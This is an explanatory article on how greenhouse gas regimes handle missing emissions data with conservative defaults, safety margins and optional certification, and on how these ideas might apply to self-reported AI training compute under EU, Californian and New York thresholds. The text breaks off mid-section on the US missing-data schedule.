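# Conservative default values and missing-data rules in greenhouse gas reporting, and their possible use for AI training compute

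## Reported totals and the problem of missing data

A conservative default value is a deliberately unfavourable number that a regulator uses when a firm has no acceptable measurement. Greenhouse gas regimes need such numbers because they charge firms for pollution that the firms themselves measure, and some measurements are missing. Meters break, staff lose files, and some plants never install the instruments. The default has to be high enough that firms save money by keeping good records rather than losing them. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Several laws impose duties on AI developers according to how much computation they used to train a model, and the developers measure that computation themselves.

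### How an emissions regime works

Most carbon pricing regimes are either carbon taxes or emissions trading systems. Under a carbon tax, the operator (the firm that runs an emitting installation and must report its emissions) pays a fixed sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits. Under emissions trading, the government issues a limited number of allowances, and the operator must hand back, or "surrender", one for each tonne it emitted.

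The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which has run since 2005, follows a yearly cycle. Before the cycle begins, the operator writes a monitoring plan and a national authority approves it. The operator monitors emissions from January to December, adds them up and reports the total to a verifier. The verifier is an independent auditor whom the operator hires from a list of accredited firms. It examines the data and usually visits the site, and the operator must correct any errors found. The authority must receive the verified report by 31 March, and later in the year the operator surrenders allowances to match the total. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a short guide for operators, describes the aim as ensuring that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported".

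Some installations measure CO2 directly, with instruments in the chimney. For plants that burn coal or gas, though, the common method is a calculation:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the measured quantity that drives emissions, such as tonnes of coal or cubic metres of gas. The emission factor is the amount of CO2 released per unit of activity. In the Commission's guide, emissions from a solid fuel equal the tonnes of fuel multiplied by the energy per tonne, the CO2 per unit of energy, and the share of the carbon that burns.

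A gas-fired power plant that burns 1 million gigajoules of gas a month emits 56,000 tonnes of CO2 a month, or 672,000 tonnes a year, at a typical emission factor for natural gas of 0.056 tonnes per gigajoule. If the gas meter's memory fails and the June readings are lost, an operator who leaves June blank will report only 616,000 tonnes, even though the plant's emissions haven't changed. At an allowance price of, for example, €75 per tonne, the operator would save €4.2 million.

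Such a crude omission would probably be caught. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which contains the European Commission's detailed monitoring rules, requires operators to check that their data are complete and, where they can, to compare fuel purchases with changes in stock and recorded consumption. The gas supplier's invoices would reveal that June was missing. But invoices may cover a different period or several boilers at once, and somebody still has to choose a number for June.

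### Four ways for data to be missing

Who chooses that number, and from what evidence, depends on why the data are missing.

The June readings are a case of lost data. The operator had a working method, and the other eleven months provide plenty of data for an estimate. Under the European Commission's regulation, the operator makes the estimate itself, using a written method that the authority has approved, and the result must be "conservative surrogate data". Surrogate data are estimates that fill a gap in an otherwise measured record. The regulation defines "conservative" as resting on assumptions that ensure "no under-estimation of annual emissions occurs", but this definition does not limit how far the estimate can exceed actual emissions.

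When a quantity was never measured, there is no surrounding record from which to estimate it. A plant may weigh its coal but never have it analysed, so it knows the tonnage but not the carbon content. The EU rules sort methods into "tiers" of data quality. For emission factors, the highest tier requires sampling and analysis, while on lower tiers the operator uses a default value, a figure fixed in advance for anyone without an accepted measurement. An operator that falls short of the tier required for its size must improve its method or show that doing so is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. Data of this kind are therefore often missing because of a choice about cost.

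Other data exist, but no outsider can verify them. For example, an operator's spreadsheet has a figure for June, which may well be right, but the raw meter log and the calibration certificate are gone. EU operators must keep their records for at least ten years, in a state that allows a verifier to check the annual report. If the report has not been verified under the rules, or does not comply with the regulation, the national authority must make its own conservative estimate of the installation's emissions.

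Finally, the operator may submit no report at all. Once the deadline passes, the authority has the same duty to estimate emissions. It has less to work with than when a report is unverifiable, because it has no figure from the operator to compare with other evidence. It also cannot tell whether the operator is disorganized or hiding unusually high emissions that year.

### Why a neutral average invites trouble

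The obvious estimate for June is the average of the other eleven months. If meters fail at random, this works well, because some lost months will have been busier than average and others quieter, and over many plants and years the errors cancel.

They stop cancelling when the operator has a say in what goes missing. Suppose the lost month is a cold January in which the plant burned 1.5 million gigajoules, while the other months averaged 1 million. Filling January with the average gives a yearly total of 12 million gigajoules when the true figure is 12.5 million. The report is 28,000 tonnes short, worth €2.1 million at the same price. In general,

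shortfall = number of missing months × (average of the missing months − average of the recorded months)

When data are lost at random, the bracketed term is zero on average. An operator that can choose which data go missing will make it positive, because losing data from a high-emission month lowers its bill, while losing data from a low-emission month raises it. The reported total across all operators is then too low, and where the law caps the number of allowances, actual emissions exceed the cap.

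An operator can create gaps in its data without damaging a meter. It decides how quickly to repair an instrument, whether to buy a spare and how carefully to archive the logs, and it can be slower or less careful in a busy month. It may also decide that certain readings look faulty. The EU regulation was evidently written with this in mind. Operators must, as far as possible, set their criteria for rejecting data in advance, and they must separate conflicting duties among their staff. Where no other control exists, someone who took no part in recording a figure must confirm it.

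An average across firms has the same weakness. If every plant without a laboratory analysis may use the average emission factor for its fuel, only plants with cleaner coal than average benefit from commissioning an analysis. The plants that still use the average factor are then dirtier than average.

### Training compute

An AI developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

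FLOP measure an amount, as tonnes do, while FLOP per second measure speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week at top speed. Chips usually run below their top speed, so a developer would need more chips or more time, and the gap between top and actual speed complicates any attempt to reconstruct training compute from hardware records.

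Legislators want to know which models might be dangerous, but this is hard to establish before a model exists. Training compute is available earlier. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release, and that a company renting out the chips could check it without seeing trade secrets. They add that it tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms. Most importantly, it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that models make smaller prediction errors as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Developers also cannot easily avoid the measure by using less compute, since that generally makes a model weaker.

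Training compute resembles activity data in emissions reporting. But chemistry gives a reliable factor for converting gas into CO2, and nobody has a comparable factor for converting FLOP into risk. Heim and Koessler accept this, so they want thresholds to serve only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the link between training compute and capability is weakening, partly because newer models become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which does not count as training. They still judged compute the best proxy available before release, and suggested aiming thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

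Sources also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. That now seems the better choice, since Erben and colleagues describe training methods that blur the line between the initial run and what follows it. But it gives developers more separate jobs to log and more chances to miss one.

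### The thresholds in force

The lowest threshold is in the European Commission's guidelines, set out in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then supply information to firms that build on the model and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The guidelines are not legally binding. The law firm Freshfields notes that the threshold is only indicative, because a model that just transcribes speech does not qualify however much compute went into it, and a broadly capable model below the threshold may still qualify.

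Crossing 10^25 FLOP has heavier consequences. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models looked likely to exceed the threshold within months. Since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million,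 whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. It appeared in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and state legislators have since used it. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The developer of such a "frontier model" must publish a transparency report when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law has been in force since January 2026.

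New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the negotiated final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition and revenue tier almost word for word but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

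When emissions carry a price, every tonne missing from a report saves the company money, whereas a missing FLOP matters only if it puts the total below a regulatory threshold. Suppose a training run uses 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over twelve weeks. If the developer loses one week's logs and counts that week as zero, the reported total is 0.96 × 10^25, just below the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The same loss from a run of 3 × 10^25 leaves 2.75 × 10^25, and the developer's duties do not change.

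The four kinds of missing data in greenhouse gas reporting carry over fairly directly to AI training compute. A developer can lose a week of logs from one cluster. It may never have counted the compute used to generate synthetic data. It may have complete logs that no outsider can check, or it may train a large model and never notify anyone.

The transparency reports that California and New York require do not have to include the compute figure, so they are little help to an outsider who doubts that a developer is below the threshold. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to revise the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition.

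## Why a high default value can make measurement worthwhile

An operator without an accepted measurement can pay to obtain one or live with the default value. Measuring saves it money when

price × (default − true emissions) > cost of measuring and verifying

The price is the tax rate or allowance price per tonne, and the default is the tonnage an operator is charged for when it has no accepted figure. True emissions are what a good measurement would show, and the operator can usually estimate them in advance because it knows its own fuel and equipment. The cost of measuring includes instruments, laboratory analysis, staff time, the verifier's fee and any commercial harm from letting outsiders see the data.

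If the default is lower than an operator's true emissions, the operator would lose by measuring, so it won't measure even when measurement is free. Raising the default makes measurement worthwhile for more operators, starting with those with the lowest emissions. Under the AI laws' compute thresholds, the gain from measuring would instead be the cost of the duties that a developer avoids by proving that it stayed below the threshold.

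### One industry under different defaults

Suppose every firm in an industry makes 10,000 units of a product a year, and the firms differ only in emissions intensity, the tonnes of CO2 emitted per unit. Intensities range evenly from 0 to 2, so the average is 1.0. Measurement and verification cost each firm €15 per unit, or €150,000 a year. At €75 per tonne, that is equivalent to 0.2 tonnes per unit, so a firm discloses if its intensity is more than 0.2 below the default.

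With the default fixed at the average of 1.0, firms below 0.8 disclose and the other 60% don't. Those 60% emit 1.4 on average but pay for 1.0, so the reported total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 tonnes per unit too low, or 24%. The regulator would have got the total exactly right by charging every firm for 1.0 and accepting no measurements. The total is too low because the cleaner firms report their own lower emissions while the default for the rest stays at 1.0.

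Now suppose the regulator resets the default each year to the true average of the firms that did not disclose the year before. After the first year that average is 1.4, so firms up to 1.2 now disclose. The remaining firms average 1.6, which becomes the next default, followed by 1.7 and 1.75. Each increase is half the previous one, and the default settles at 1.8. At that level firms below 1.6 disclose and the remaining 20% average 1.8, so the total is correct. Economists call this process unravelling. When the cleanest firms disclose, the average of the rest rises, which gives the next cleanest a reason to disclose too.

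A regulator could also skip the rounds and charge firms that don't disclose for the worst case, 2.0, from the start. Firms below 1.8 would disclose. The remaining 10% would emit 1.9 on average but pay for 2.0, which would overstate total emissions by 1%. A default of 2.2 would make disclosure worthwhile even for the highest-emitting firm.

| Default | Firms not disclosing | Their true average | Error in the reported total | Industry's spending on disclosure (tonne-equivalents per unit) |
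|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, fixed average | 60% | 1.4 | 24% too low | 0.08 |
| 1.8, reset to the undisclosed average | 20% | 1.8 | none | 0.16 |
| 2.0, worst case | 10% | 1.9 | 1% too high | 0.18 |
| 2.2, worst case plus disclosure cost | 0% | – | none | 0.20 |

The spending in the last column is justified because disclosure gives firms a reason to cut emissions, even though it doesn't reduce them by itself. A firm on the default pays the same charge even if it becomes cleaner, whereas a firm that discloses saves the price of every tonne it cuts.

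The results are sensitive to the cost of disclosure. With a reset default, the share of firms that don't disclose in this example equals the cost in tonnes, so 40% don't disclose at a cost of 0.4, and none disclose at 1.0 or more. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) contains the same calculation for used cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, where no seller buys a certificate that costs more than half the value of the best car. Halving the carbon price doubles the cost in tonnes. So does halving the size of the firm, if the cost of a monitoring system doesn't depend on output. The worst-case default keeps more firms disclosing when measurement is expensive, but it makes the error in the total larger. With a cost of 1.0, half the firms stay on the default and the total is 25% too high.

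### From warranties to penalty defaults

The theory began with markets in which no regulator sets a default value. A seller knows how good its product is and can prove it, for example by offering a warranty. Buyers suspect that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide, so the best sellers prove their quality. Buyers then think less of those who remain silent, which leads the next best sellers to offer proof, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain from it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this result to two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and gives its two conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. Later economists relaxed each condition and found that some sellers then stay silent.

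A disclosure cost doesn't always prevent full unravelling, though. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which concerns what company managers tell investors, shows that everyone can end up disclosing unless some managers would get less, after paying the cost, than investors would offer on the most pessimistic view of silence. The 2.2 default in the table works for the same reason. Sensible investors can't value a silent company below the worst it could be, but a regulator can set a default above the emissions of the dirtiest plant.

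Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner made a related argument about contract law in the Yale Law Journal in 1989. They argued that when a contract leaves something out, courts should sometimes fill the gap with a "penalty default", a term that at least one party would dislike, instead of following the conventional advice to supply the term most parties would have wanted. The party that dislikes the term then has a reason to raise the subject beforehand and reveal what it knows. In American sales law, for instance, a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can write down a quantity far more cheaply than a court can reconstruct it later. Similarly, the operator of the gas plant could have backed up its June meter readings for much less than it costs an authority to work out what they were.

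### An optional tax on emissions

Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, design a tax based on unravelling. It uses adverse selection, which economists usually regard as a problem, to extract information. Adverse selection occurs when the best members keep leaving a pool, as when healthy people drop out of an insurance scheme and premiums rise for the rest.

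They consider a government that knows an industry's total emissions and each firm's output, but can't observe how much each firm emits or can't force firms to measure. The government offers every firm a choice. A firm can have its emissions verified and pay a tax on them. Otherwise it pays a tax on each unit of output, equal to the emissions tax rate times the average intensity of the uncertified firms. A firm certifies when

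profit if taxed on its own emissions − cost of certification > profit if taxed at the uncertified average

This is the earlier formula with profits in place of a fixed tonnage, since firms produce more or less depending on the tax.

The government doesn't need to know how intensities vary between firms. It starts with an output tax at the industry average. Once the cleanest firms have certified, it subtracts their verified emissions from the known total and divides the rest by the output of the other firms to get the new average. Cicala and colleagues prove that, if product prices stay fixed, repeating this leads to a stable level of certification, provided that the gap between the average of the uncertified firms and the cleanest of them shrinks as more firms certify. In the worked example, the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, where it equals the cost of disclosure and the process stops.

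They say that most commonly used distributions, including the log-normal, satisfy this condition. That seems wrong for the log-normal, whose gap shrinks at first and then widens in its long upper tail. Certification could stall early if the narrowest gap is smaller than the cost. If certification gets past that point, it should continue almost to the dirtiest firm.

Cicala and colleagues identify two gains over a plain output tax. Production shifts from dirty firms to clean ones, and certified firms have a reason to abate, meaning to cut emissions per unit. For small taxes, the gain from the shift is proportional to the variance of the intensities at which firms are taxed. By their formula, a default of 1.8 in the worked example captures 99% of the possible gain from the shift, even though a fifth of the firms never certify, because those firms have similar intensities. It captures only 80%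 of the abatement gain, since the uncertified firms have no reason to abate.

They also conclude that too many firms certify when the choice is left to them. Part of a firm's gain from certifying is a lower tax bill, which uncertified firms make up for by paying more. Society gains nothing from this shift, but certification uses real resources. The best policy therefore adds a fee for certifying, equal to the tax saving of the last firm to certify. The fee falls to zero if certification is free. This is a reason not to set a default as high as possible, because at some point the extra measurement costs more than it is worth.

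### Methane wells and Brazilian steel

Both applications are simulations that use real data. For methane, Cicala and colleagues took every well drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which supplies about 30% of US oil, and projected each well's output over eight years. Almost nobody monitors these wells individually, so Cicala and colleagues assigned each one an emission rate by drawing repeatedly from the measurements in a ground survey. The survey had measured a random sample of sites and found that 15% of them produced 70% of the emissions. Cicala and colleagues valued methane damage at $1,500 per tonne, and used earlier studies to estimate how strongly drilling responds to prices and how much it costs firms to stop leaks.

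The wells would leak about 2.1 million tonnes of methane, causing about $3.2 billion of damage. An output tax at the average rate, just over $1 per barrel, would cut emissions by about 4%. A tax on each well's own emissions would cut them by about 80%, for a net gain of $1.27 billion (95% confidence interval: $0.57 billion to $2.80 billion).

When certification first opens, with the output tax still at the average, about 65% of sites choose it. This achieves almost nothing, because these are the cleaner wells and the others pay the same tax as before. Raising the output tax to the average of the uncertified sites produces a gain of about $300 million and leads another 20% of sites to certify. Further updates leave only the very dirtiest wells uncertified, and they eventually certify too because they can then save tax by fixing leaks. The gain is about $425,000 per site. Cicala and colleagues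 estimate that certification costs at most about $100,000, for monthly inspections over eight years and $40,000 of equipment, so they expect the optional tax to do nearly as well as a compulsory one.

The paper explains that the 80% figure is too high because it comes from an approximation that works best for small taxes and that implies drilling a negative number of the leakiest wells. An exact calculation, which requires more assumptions about costs, gives a 54% cut and almost the same net gain, $1.20 billion. *Incentives to Emit in Upstream Oil and Gas*, a March 2026 research brief from Harvard's Salata Institute, uses a different model and finds that the same $1,500 tax would cut methane from Permian production by at most 7%, and by less when pipelines are congested. In that model, emissions depend on oil and gas prices and the cost of pipeline transport, so a driller with nowhere to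 send its gas can do less in response to the tax. If that model is more accurate, certification would still show how much each producer emits, but most of the gain from cutting emissions would disappear.

A country can't order foreign factories to measure their emissions, but it can charge a tariff based on average emissions intensity and let exporters prove that they are cleaner. Cicala and colleagues modelled this for steel exports from Brazil to the rich countries of the OECD in 2019, assuming a carbon price of $51 and a certification cost of about $0.49 per tonne of steel. Brazilian blast furnaces emit about 2.07 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, while electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, emit about 0.46. As a benchmark, they calculated that extending the OECD's carbon tax to all Brazilian production would be worth $1,212 million.

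A flat tariff achieves $714 million of that. Optional certification without a fee achieves $6 million less because of what Cicala and colleagues call backfilling. Clean mills certify and export, while dirty ones expand to supply Brazil, where they pay no carbon tax. The high default doesn't affect a mill that can sell where the default doesn't apply. With the best certification fee, the gain rises to $866 million, and emissions fall by 11.1 million tonnes, compared with 5.6 million under the tariff.

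Henriet (2023), discussing the paper at a policy forum in Paris, questioned the assumption that clean and dirty mills have the same production costs. In an extreme case where only clean producers can expand, only foreign buyers respond to price, and nobody can abate, optional certification would raise emissions above their level with no border charge, whereas a flat tariff would not. Exporters may also send their cleanest output to the country with the tax and change nothing else, as with carbon-free electricity diverted to California. In response to the backfilling problem, Cicala and colleagues say governments can observe the price gap between the two markets and restrict certification when it narrows. Their domestic model lets costs differ between firms, and the results hold when firms are weighted by output, but their steel estimates don't allow for cost differences.

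Cicala and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026. The new abstract mentions the methane application and an extension to international carbon policy but no longer mentions steel, so the Brazilian figures are best treated as an illustration. The EU's border levy resembles the design, as Cicala and colleagues pointed out in 2023. It charges undocumented imports based on a country-average emissions figure plus a mark-up.

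### Where the argument weakens

As the worked example showed, the cost of disclosure can deter firms from disclosing. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that a small verification cost need not prevent full disclosure if the audience interprets information imperfectly. Firms that are nearly indifferent about disclosing do so because the audience may judge them to be better than they are. This would explain why many large companies buy sustainability ratings that critics call costly and unreliable. The effect is weaker under a carbon tax, because the authority charges for the tonnes in the verified report. A more practical response is to make measurement cheaper, for instance by sharing equipment or accepting simpler methods from small firms.

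Poor verification does more damage than high measurement costs. Suppose the approved monitors miss a quarter of every firm's emissions. Even the dirtiest firm, with a true intensity of 2.0, can document 1.5. Measuring costs it 0.2 and saves it 0.3 compared with the default of 1.8, so every firm discloses and the reported total is 25% too low. The regulator would have done about as well with the fixed average, and the firms would have spent less.

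Natural gas certification suggests that this is a real risk. Nearly 40% of US gas carries a third-party certificate, according to Earthworks' *Certified Gaslighting*. Earthworks' fieldwork with Oil Change International found that the monitors at certified wells regularly miss pollution events. Both groups campaign against fossil fuels. An investigation by Drilled, Gas Outlook and The Guardian similarly suggested that MiQ, which grades gas facilities from A to F using site visits and satellite data, may significantly underestimate methane from the facilities it certifies.

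An independent estimate of total emissions is the best protection against under-reporting. If certified firms declare 0.75 per unit on average and aerial measurements imply 1.0, the regulator knows that some emissions are missing, but not whose. Cicala and colleagues cite remote-sensing estimates that put Permian methane leaks at 3 to 15 times the amount in the federal reporting programme. Tighter checks are another remedy, but *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* suggests that controls on the quality of ratings can reduce voluntary adoption.

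A firm may also withhold data because they would reveal something valuable. A competitor can learn about yields or fuel contracts from emissions per tonne of a chemical. In the formula, the value of the secret is part of the cost, so a firm with an important enough secret will accept almost any default. Regulators could lower this cost by letting an accredited verifier see the records in confidence and pass on only the total. That works if the firm trusts the verifier and the total reveals nothing sensitive.

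Unravelling also depends on somebody updating the default, and the firms still on it will lobby against every increase. Cicala and colleagues think gradual change helps because each round leaves fewer opponents, and the certified firms have no reason to side with them. The US government can also raise the royalty on oil and gas from federal land without a new law. In 2021 the House of Representatives passed a methane fee based on Cicala and colleagues' design, but the version that became law is compulsory and calculates emissions from standard factors for each type of equipment.

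A worst-case default needs no such rounds, but the regulator has to know the worst case. If the dirtiest plants emit 3.0 and the default is 2.0, their operators are better off not reporting their actual emissions.

Finally, some firms can't disclose because an instrument failed or the records burned. Suppose this is true of a fifth of the firms in the worked example, clean and dirty alike. The clean ones lower the average emissions of undisclosed firms, so a default reset to that average settles at about 1.36 instead of 1.8. The lower default gives dirty firms less reason to disclose, and among firms that are able to disclose, the share that doesn't rises from 20% to 42%. Assigning the worst case to every undisclosed firm prevents this, but it also assigns 2.0 to firms that can't disclose and emit 1.0 on average, and the total comes out 21% too high. The regulator can avoid both errors only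 if it can tell a firm that lost its data from one that never collected any, and if the firm that lost its data has other records from which to estimate what is missing.

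## Filling gaps in a measured record

Missing data are easiest to replace when a monitor fails for only a few days, because the operator still has good data from before and after the failure. The European Union lets the operator estimate the missing values but requires a safety margin that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. The United States sets a fixed schedule for power plants, in which the replacement figure rises as the monitor's record over the past year gets worse.

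### The European rule

Article 66 of the EU's monitoring regulation (Article 65 in the 2012 version) requires operators to fill gaps with conservative surrogate data. If the monitoring plan has no method for a kind of gap, the operator must write one and submit it for approval. The annual report must list every gap, with its cause, start and end, and the emissions the operator assigned to it.

The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) recommends estimates that equal or exceed the true figure 95% of the time. This is more practical than a literal reading of the regulation's requirement that "no under-estimation" occur, which would force every operator to assume the highest emissions the plant could physically produce. The guide isn't legally binding. The Commission wrote it mainly for authorities that have to estimate a plant's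 emissions themselves, but it also covers estimates by operators.

The guide takes its methods from the Compliance Forum's *Data Gaps and Non-Conformities* (2013), a working paper by a task force on monitoring. The paper starts from ordinary industrial practice. A factory that loses a reading it needs only for its own purposes will fill the gap with its best guess, or leave it blank if a good guess would take too much work. Under emissions trading the operator can't leave a blank, and a bare best guess could reward it for losing data, so the paper adds a margin related to the loss of data quality:

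reported figure = best estimate + safety margin

For the gas-fired plant that lost its June readings, the margin depends on what other evidence the operator has. Suppose every available source suggests the same consumption, 1 million gigajoules, which means 56,000 tonnes of CO2. In the table, S is the best estimate, Us is the uncertainty of the substitute meter, and Ut is the uncertainty that the plant's approved tier allows. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely values scatter around their average. The percentages are invented.

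| Evidence for June | Formula | Assumed uncertainty | Margin (tonnes) | Cost of the margin at €75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's meter, as accurate as the plant's own | S | – | 0 | 0 |
| Less accurate meters inside the plant | S + S(Us − Ut) | Us = 4%, Ut = 1.5% | 1,400 | €105,000 |
| Electricity generated in June | S + 2σ | σ = 3% | 3,360 | €252,000 |
| Gas burned in other months | S + 2σ | σ = 10% | 11,200 | €840,000 |

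The rows run from the best evidence to the weakest, and the operator should use the first one for which it has the data. In the second row, the margin covers only the uncertainty beyond the 1.5% error the rules already allowed for the original meter. In the third row, σ is calculated from the prediction errors in months when the operator has both gas and electricity readings. The Compliance Forum warns that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee a good estimate, so the operator also needs a sound reason to expect the two quantities to move together. The last row uses only the plant's own history, and σ is the spread of past monthly consumption.

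An operator that can get its supplier's readings therefore pays nothing extra for a broken meter, while one with only its old monthly totals pays €840,000. This gives operators a financial reason to keep a second source of data as well as to maintain their meters.

Some methods apply only to fuel properties such as carbon content. The operator can take a published default value and add the uncertainty stated in the same publication. It can also add 2σ to the average of its earlier laboratory results if it has at least 20 samples. The Compliance Forum suggests ten from before the gap and ten from after it. With fewer than 20, the operator must use the highest result on record.

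Sometimes the operator can't calculate a meaningful standard deviation. The Compliance Forum gives the example of a quarry where the carbonate content of the lime rises steadily as digging proceeds. The average of past samples would be too low, and their standard deviation would measure the trend rather than the uncertainty of the estimate. The operator instead projects the trend and adds a percentage, which it must justify. For erratic sources, such as gas flared during an unplanned shutdown, the operator combines several methods with an expert's opinion on why emissions couldn't have been higher. In a few calculations the operator subtracts the margin. For example, if it calculates emissions as the carbon entering the plant minus the carbon leaving in products, a low figure for the products is conservative because it raises the emissions estimate.

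The 2σ margin is larger than the 95% standard requires. If values are normally distributed, about 97.7% of them lie below the average plus 2σ, and a margin of 1.64σ would be enough. Both figures assume that the missing period resembles the recorded ones. Suppose the plant's data are lost for the cold January when it burned 1.5 million gigajoules. If the other months average 1 million with a σ of 100,000, the formula gives 1.2 million, and the operator saves €1.26 million by losing the data. The Compliance Forum says the operator must show that its historical data are representative of conditions during the gap. An authority that enforced this would reject the 1.2 million figure, since the weather and the plant's electricity output would both indicate a busy month.

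### Ten lost days

The size of the margin also depends on whether the operator applies it to each day or to the whole gap, which the formula for historical data leaves open. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tonnes a day on average, with a σ of 40 tonnes from day to day, and loses ten days of data. Adding 2σ to each day gives

10 × (1,000 + 2 × 40) = 10,800 tonnes

The operator could instead add the margin once, to the ten-day total. If the days vary independently, some busy days will offset some quiet ones, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of days. The result is

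10 × 1,000 + 2 × 40 × √10 = 10,253 tonnes

The first method gives a margin of 800 tonnes and the second gives 253. The second is right by the 95% standard. True emissions have about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10,253 tonnes and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 10,800.

Days aren't independent, though, because a plant that is busy on Monday is usually busy on Tuesday. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.5, the total would need a margin of 593 tonnes. If all ten days were perfectly correlated, it would need 800 tonnes. Adding 2σ to each day is therefore the safe choice for someone who doesn't know how the days are related.

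Applying the margin to each day also gives the operator a stronger reason to repair the meter quickly, because every extra day of delay adds 80 tonnes to the margin and costs €6,000. Applying the margin to the total is statistically accurate, but each extra day then adds less than the one before. The tenth day adds only 13 tonnes, or slightly less than €1,000.

### Why the guide has no standard margin

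A fixed margin, such as 5% on every estimate, would be simpler, but the European Commission's guide points out that no legislation sets one and that no single figure would be conservative in every case. The guide compares two series of monthly values with one month missing. The first rises smoothly on a chart scaled from 0.250 to 0.256, so a 2% margin would be almost as large as a year's movement and may be excessive. The second follows a seasonal cycle, and the same 2% may be just enough or too little. In the June example, a flat 5% would be double the margin needed with the in-plant meters and a quarter of the one needed with the plant's history, so operators with the weakest evidence would gain most from a flat rate.

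Without a fixed figure, the operator and the authority have to agree on one. The guide suggests that they discuss the highest plausible value instead of a percentage, because people find that easier to settle. In its example, the expected value for the missing month is 0.0585, and everyone agrees that a value above 0.0595 is extremely unlikely. The guide treats "extremely unlikely" as the edge of a 99% confidence interval, which lies 2.58 standard deviations from the average, and converts it to a 95% interval, whose edge lies at 1.96:

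0.0585 + 0.001 × 1.96 / 2.58 = 0.05926

The margin comes to 1.3%. This method usefully turns a judgement into a number, but the operator knows far more about the plant than the authority does and benefits if the agreed maximum is low. The main check on the operator is a verifier that the operator pays.

Operators that measure CO2 directly in the chimney have less to negotiate, because the European Commission's regulation requires them to replace each missing hour of CO2 concentration with the average for the reporting year plus two standard deviations. An hour counts as measured if the instrument delivered at least 80% of that hour's readings. If the gas flow is missing instead, the operator calculates it from the plant's mass or energy balance.

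Adding 2σ to every hour makes the margin very large by the 95% standard. If the hours varied independently, the total for ten days (240 hours) would need a margin only about a fifteenth as large. When an instrument is out of action for more than five consecutive days, the operator must tell the authority and propose improvements. The margin per hour does not depend on how long the gap lasts or how often the instrument has failed before.

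### The American schedule

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide (SO2) from power stations through emissions trading. The same law required owners to monitor and report CO2 but put no price on it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the monitoring rules, known as Part 75. The EPA presentation *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs* (Schreifels, 2012) explains that every gap in the record must be filled because the environmental goal depends on total emissions and each plant has to pay for each ton it reports.

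The replacement figure depends on the monitor's recent reliability, which the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* defines. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations.)

monitor data availability = hours with valid data ÷ hours the unit operated

Both counts cover the last 8,760 hours in which the unit was running, which is a full year for a unit that never stops. The plant's software recalculates the availability percentage for every hour of a gap. A unit running all year can lose 438 hours of data, about 18 days, before availability falls below 95%. Availability reaches 90% after 876 lost hours and 80% after 1,752.

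The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out four bands, which apply to CO2 monitors as well:

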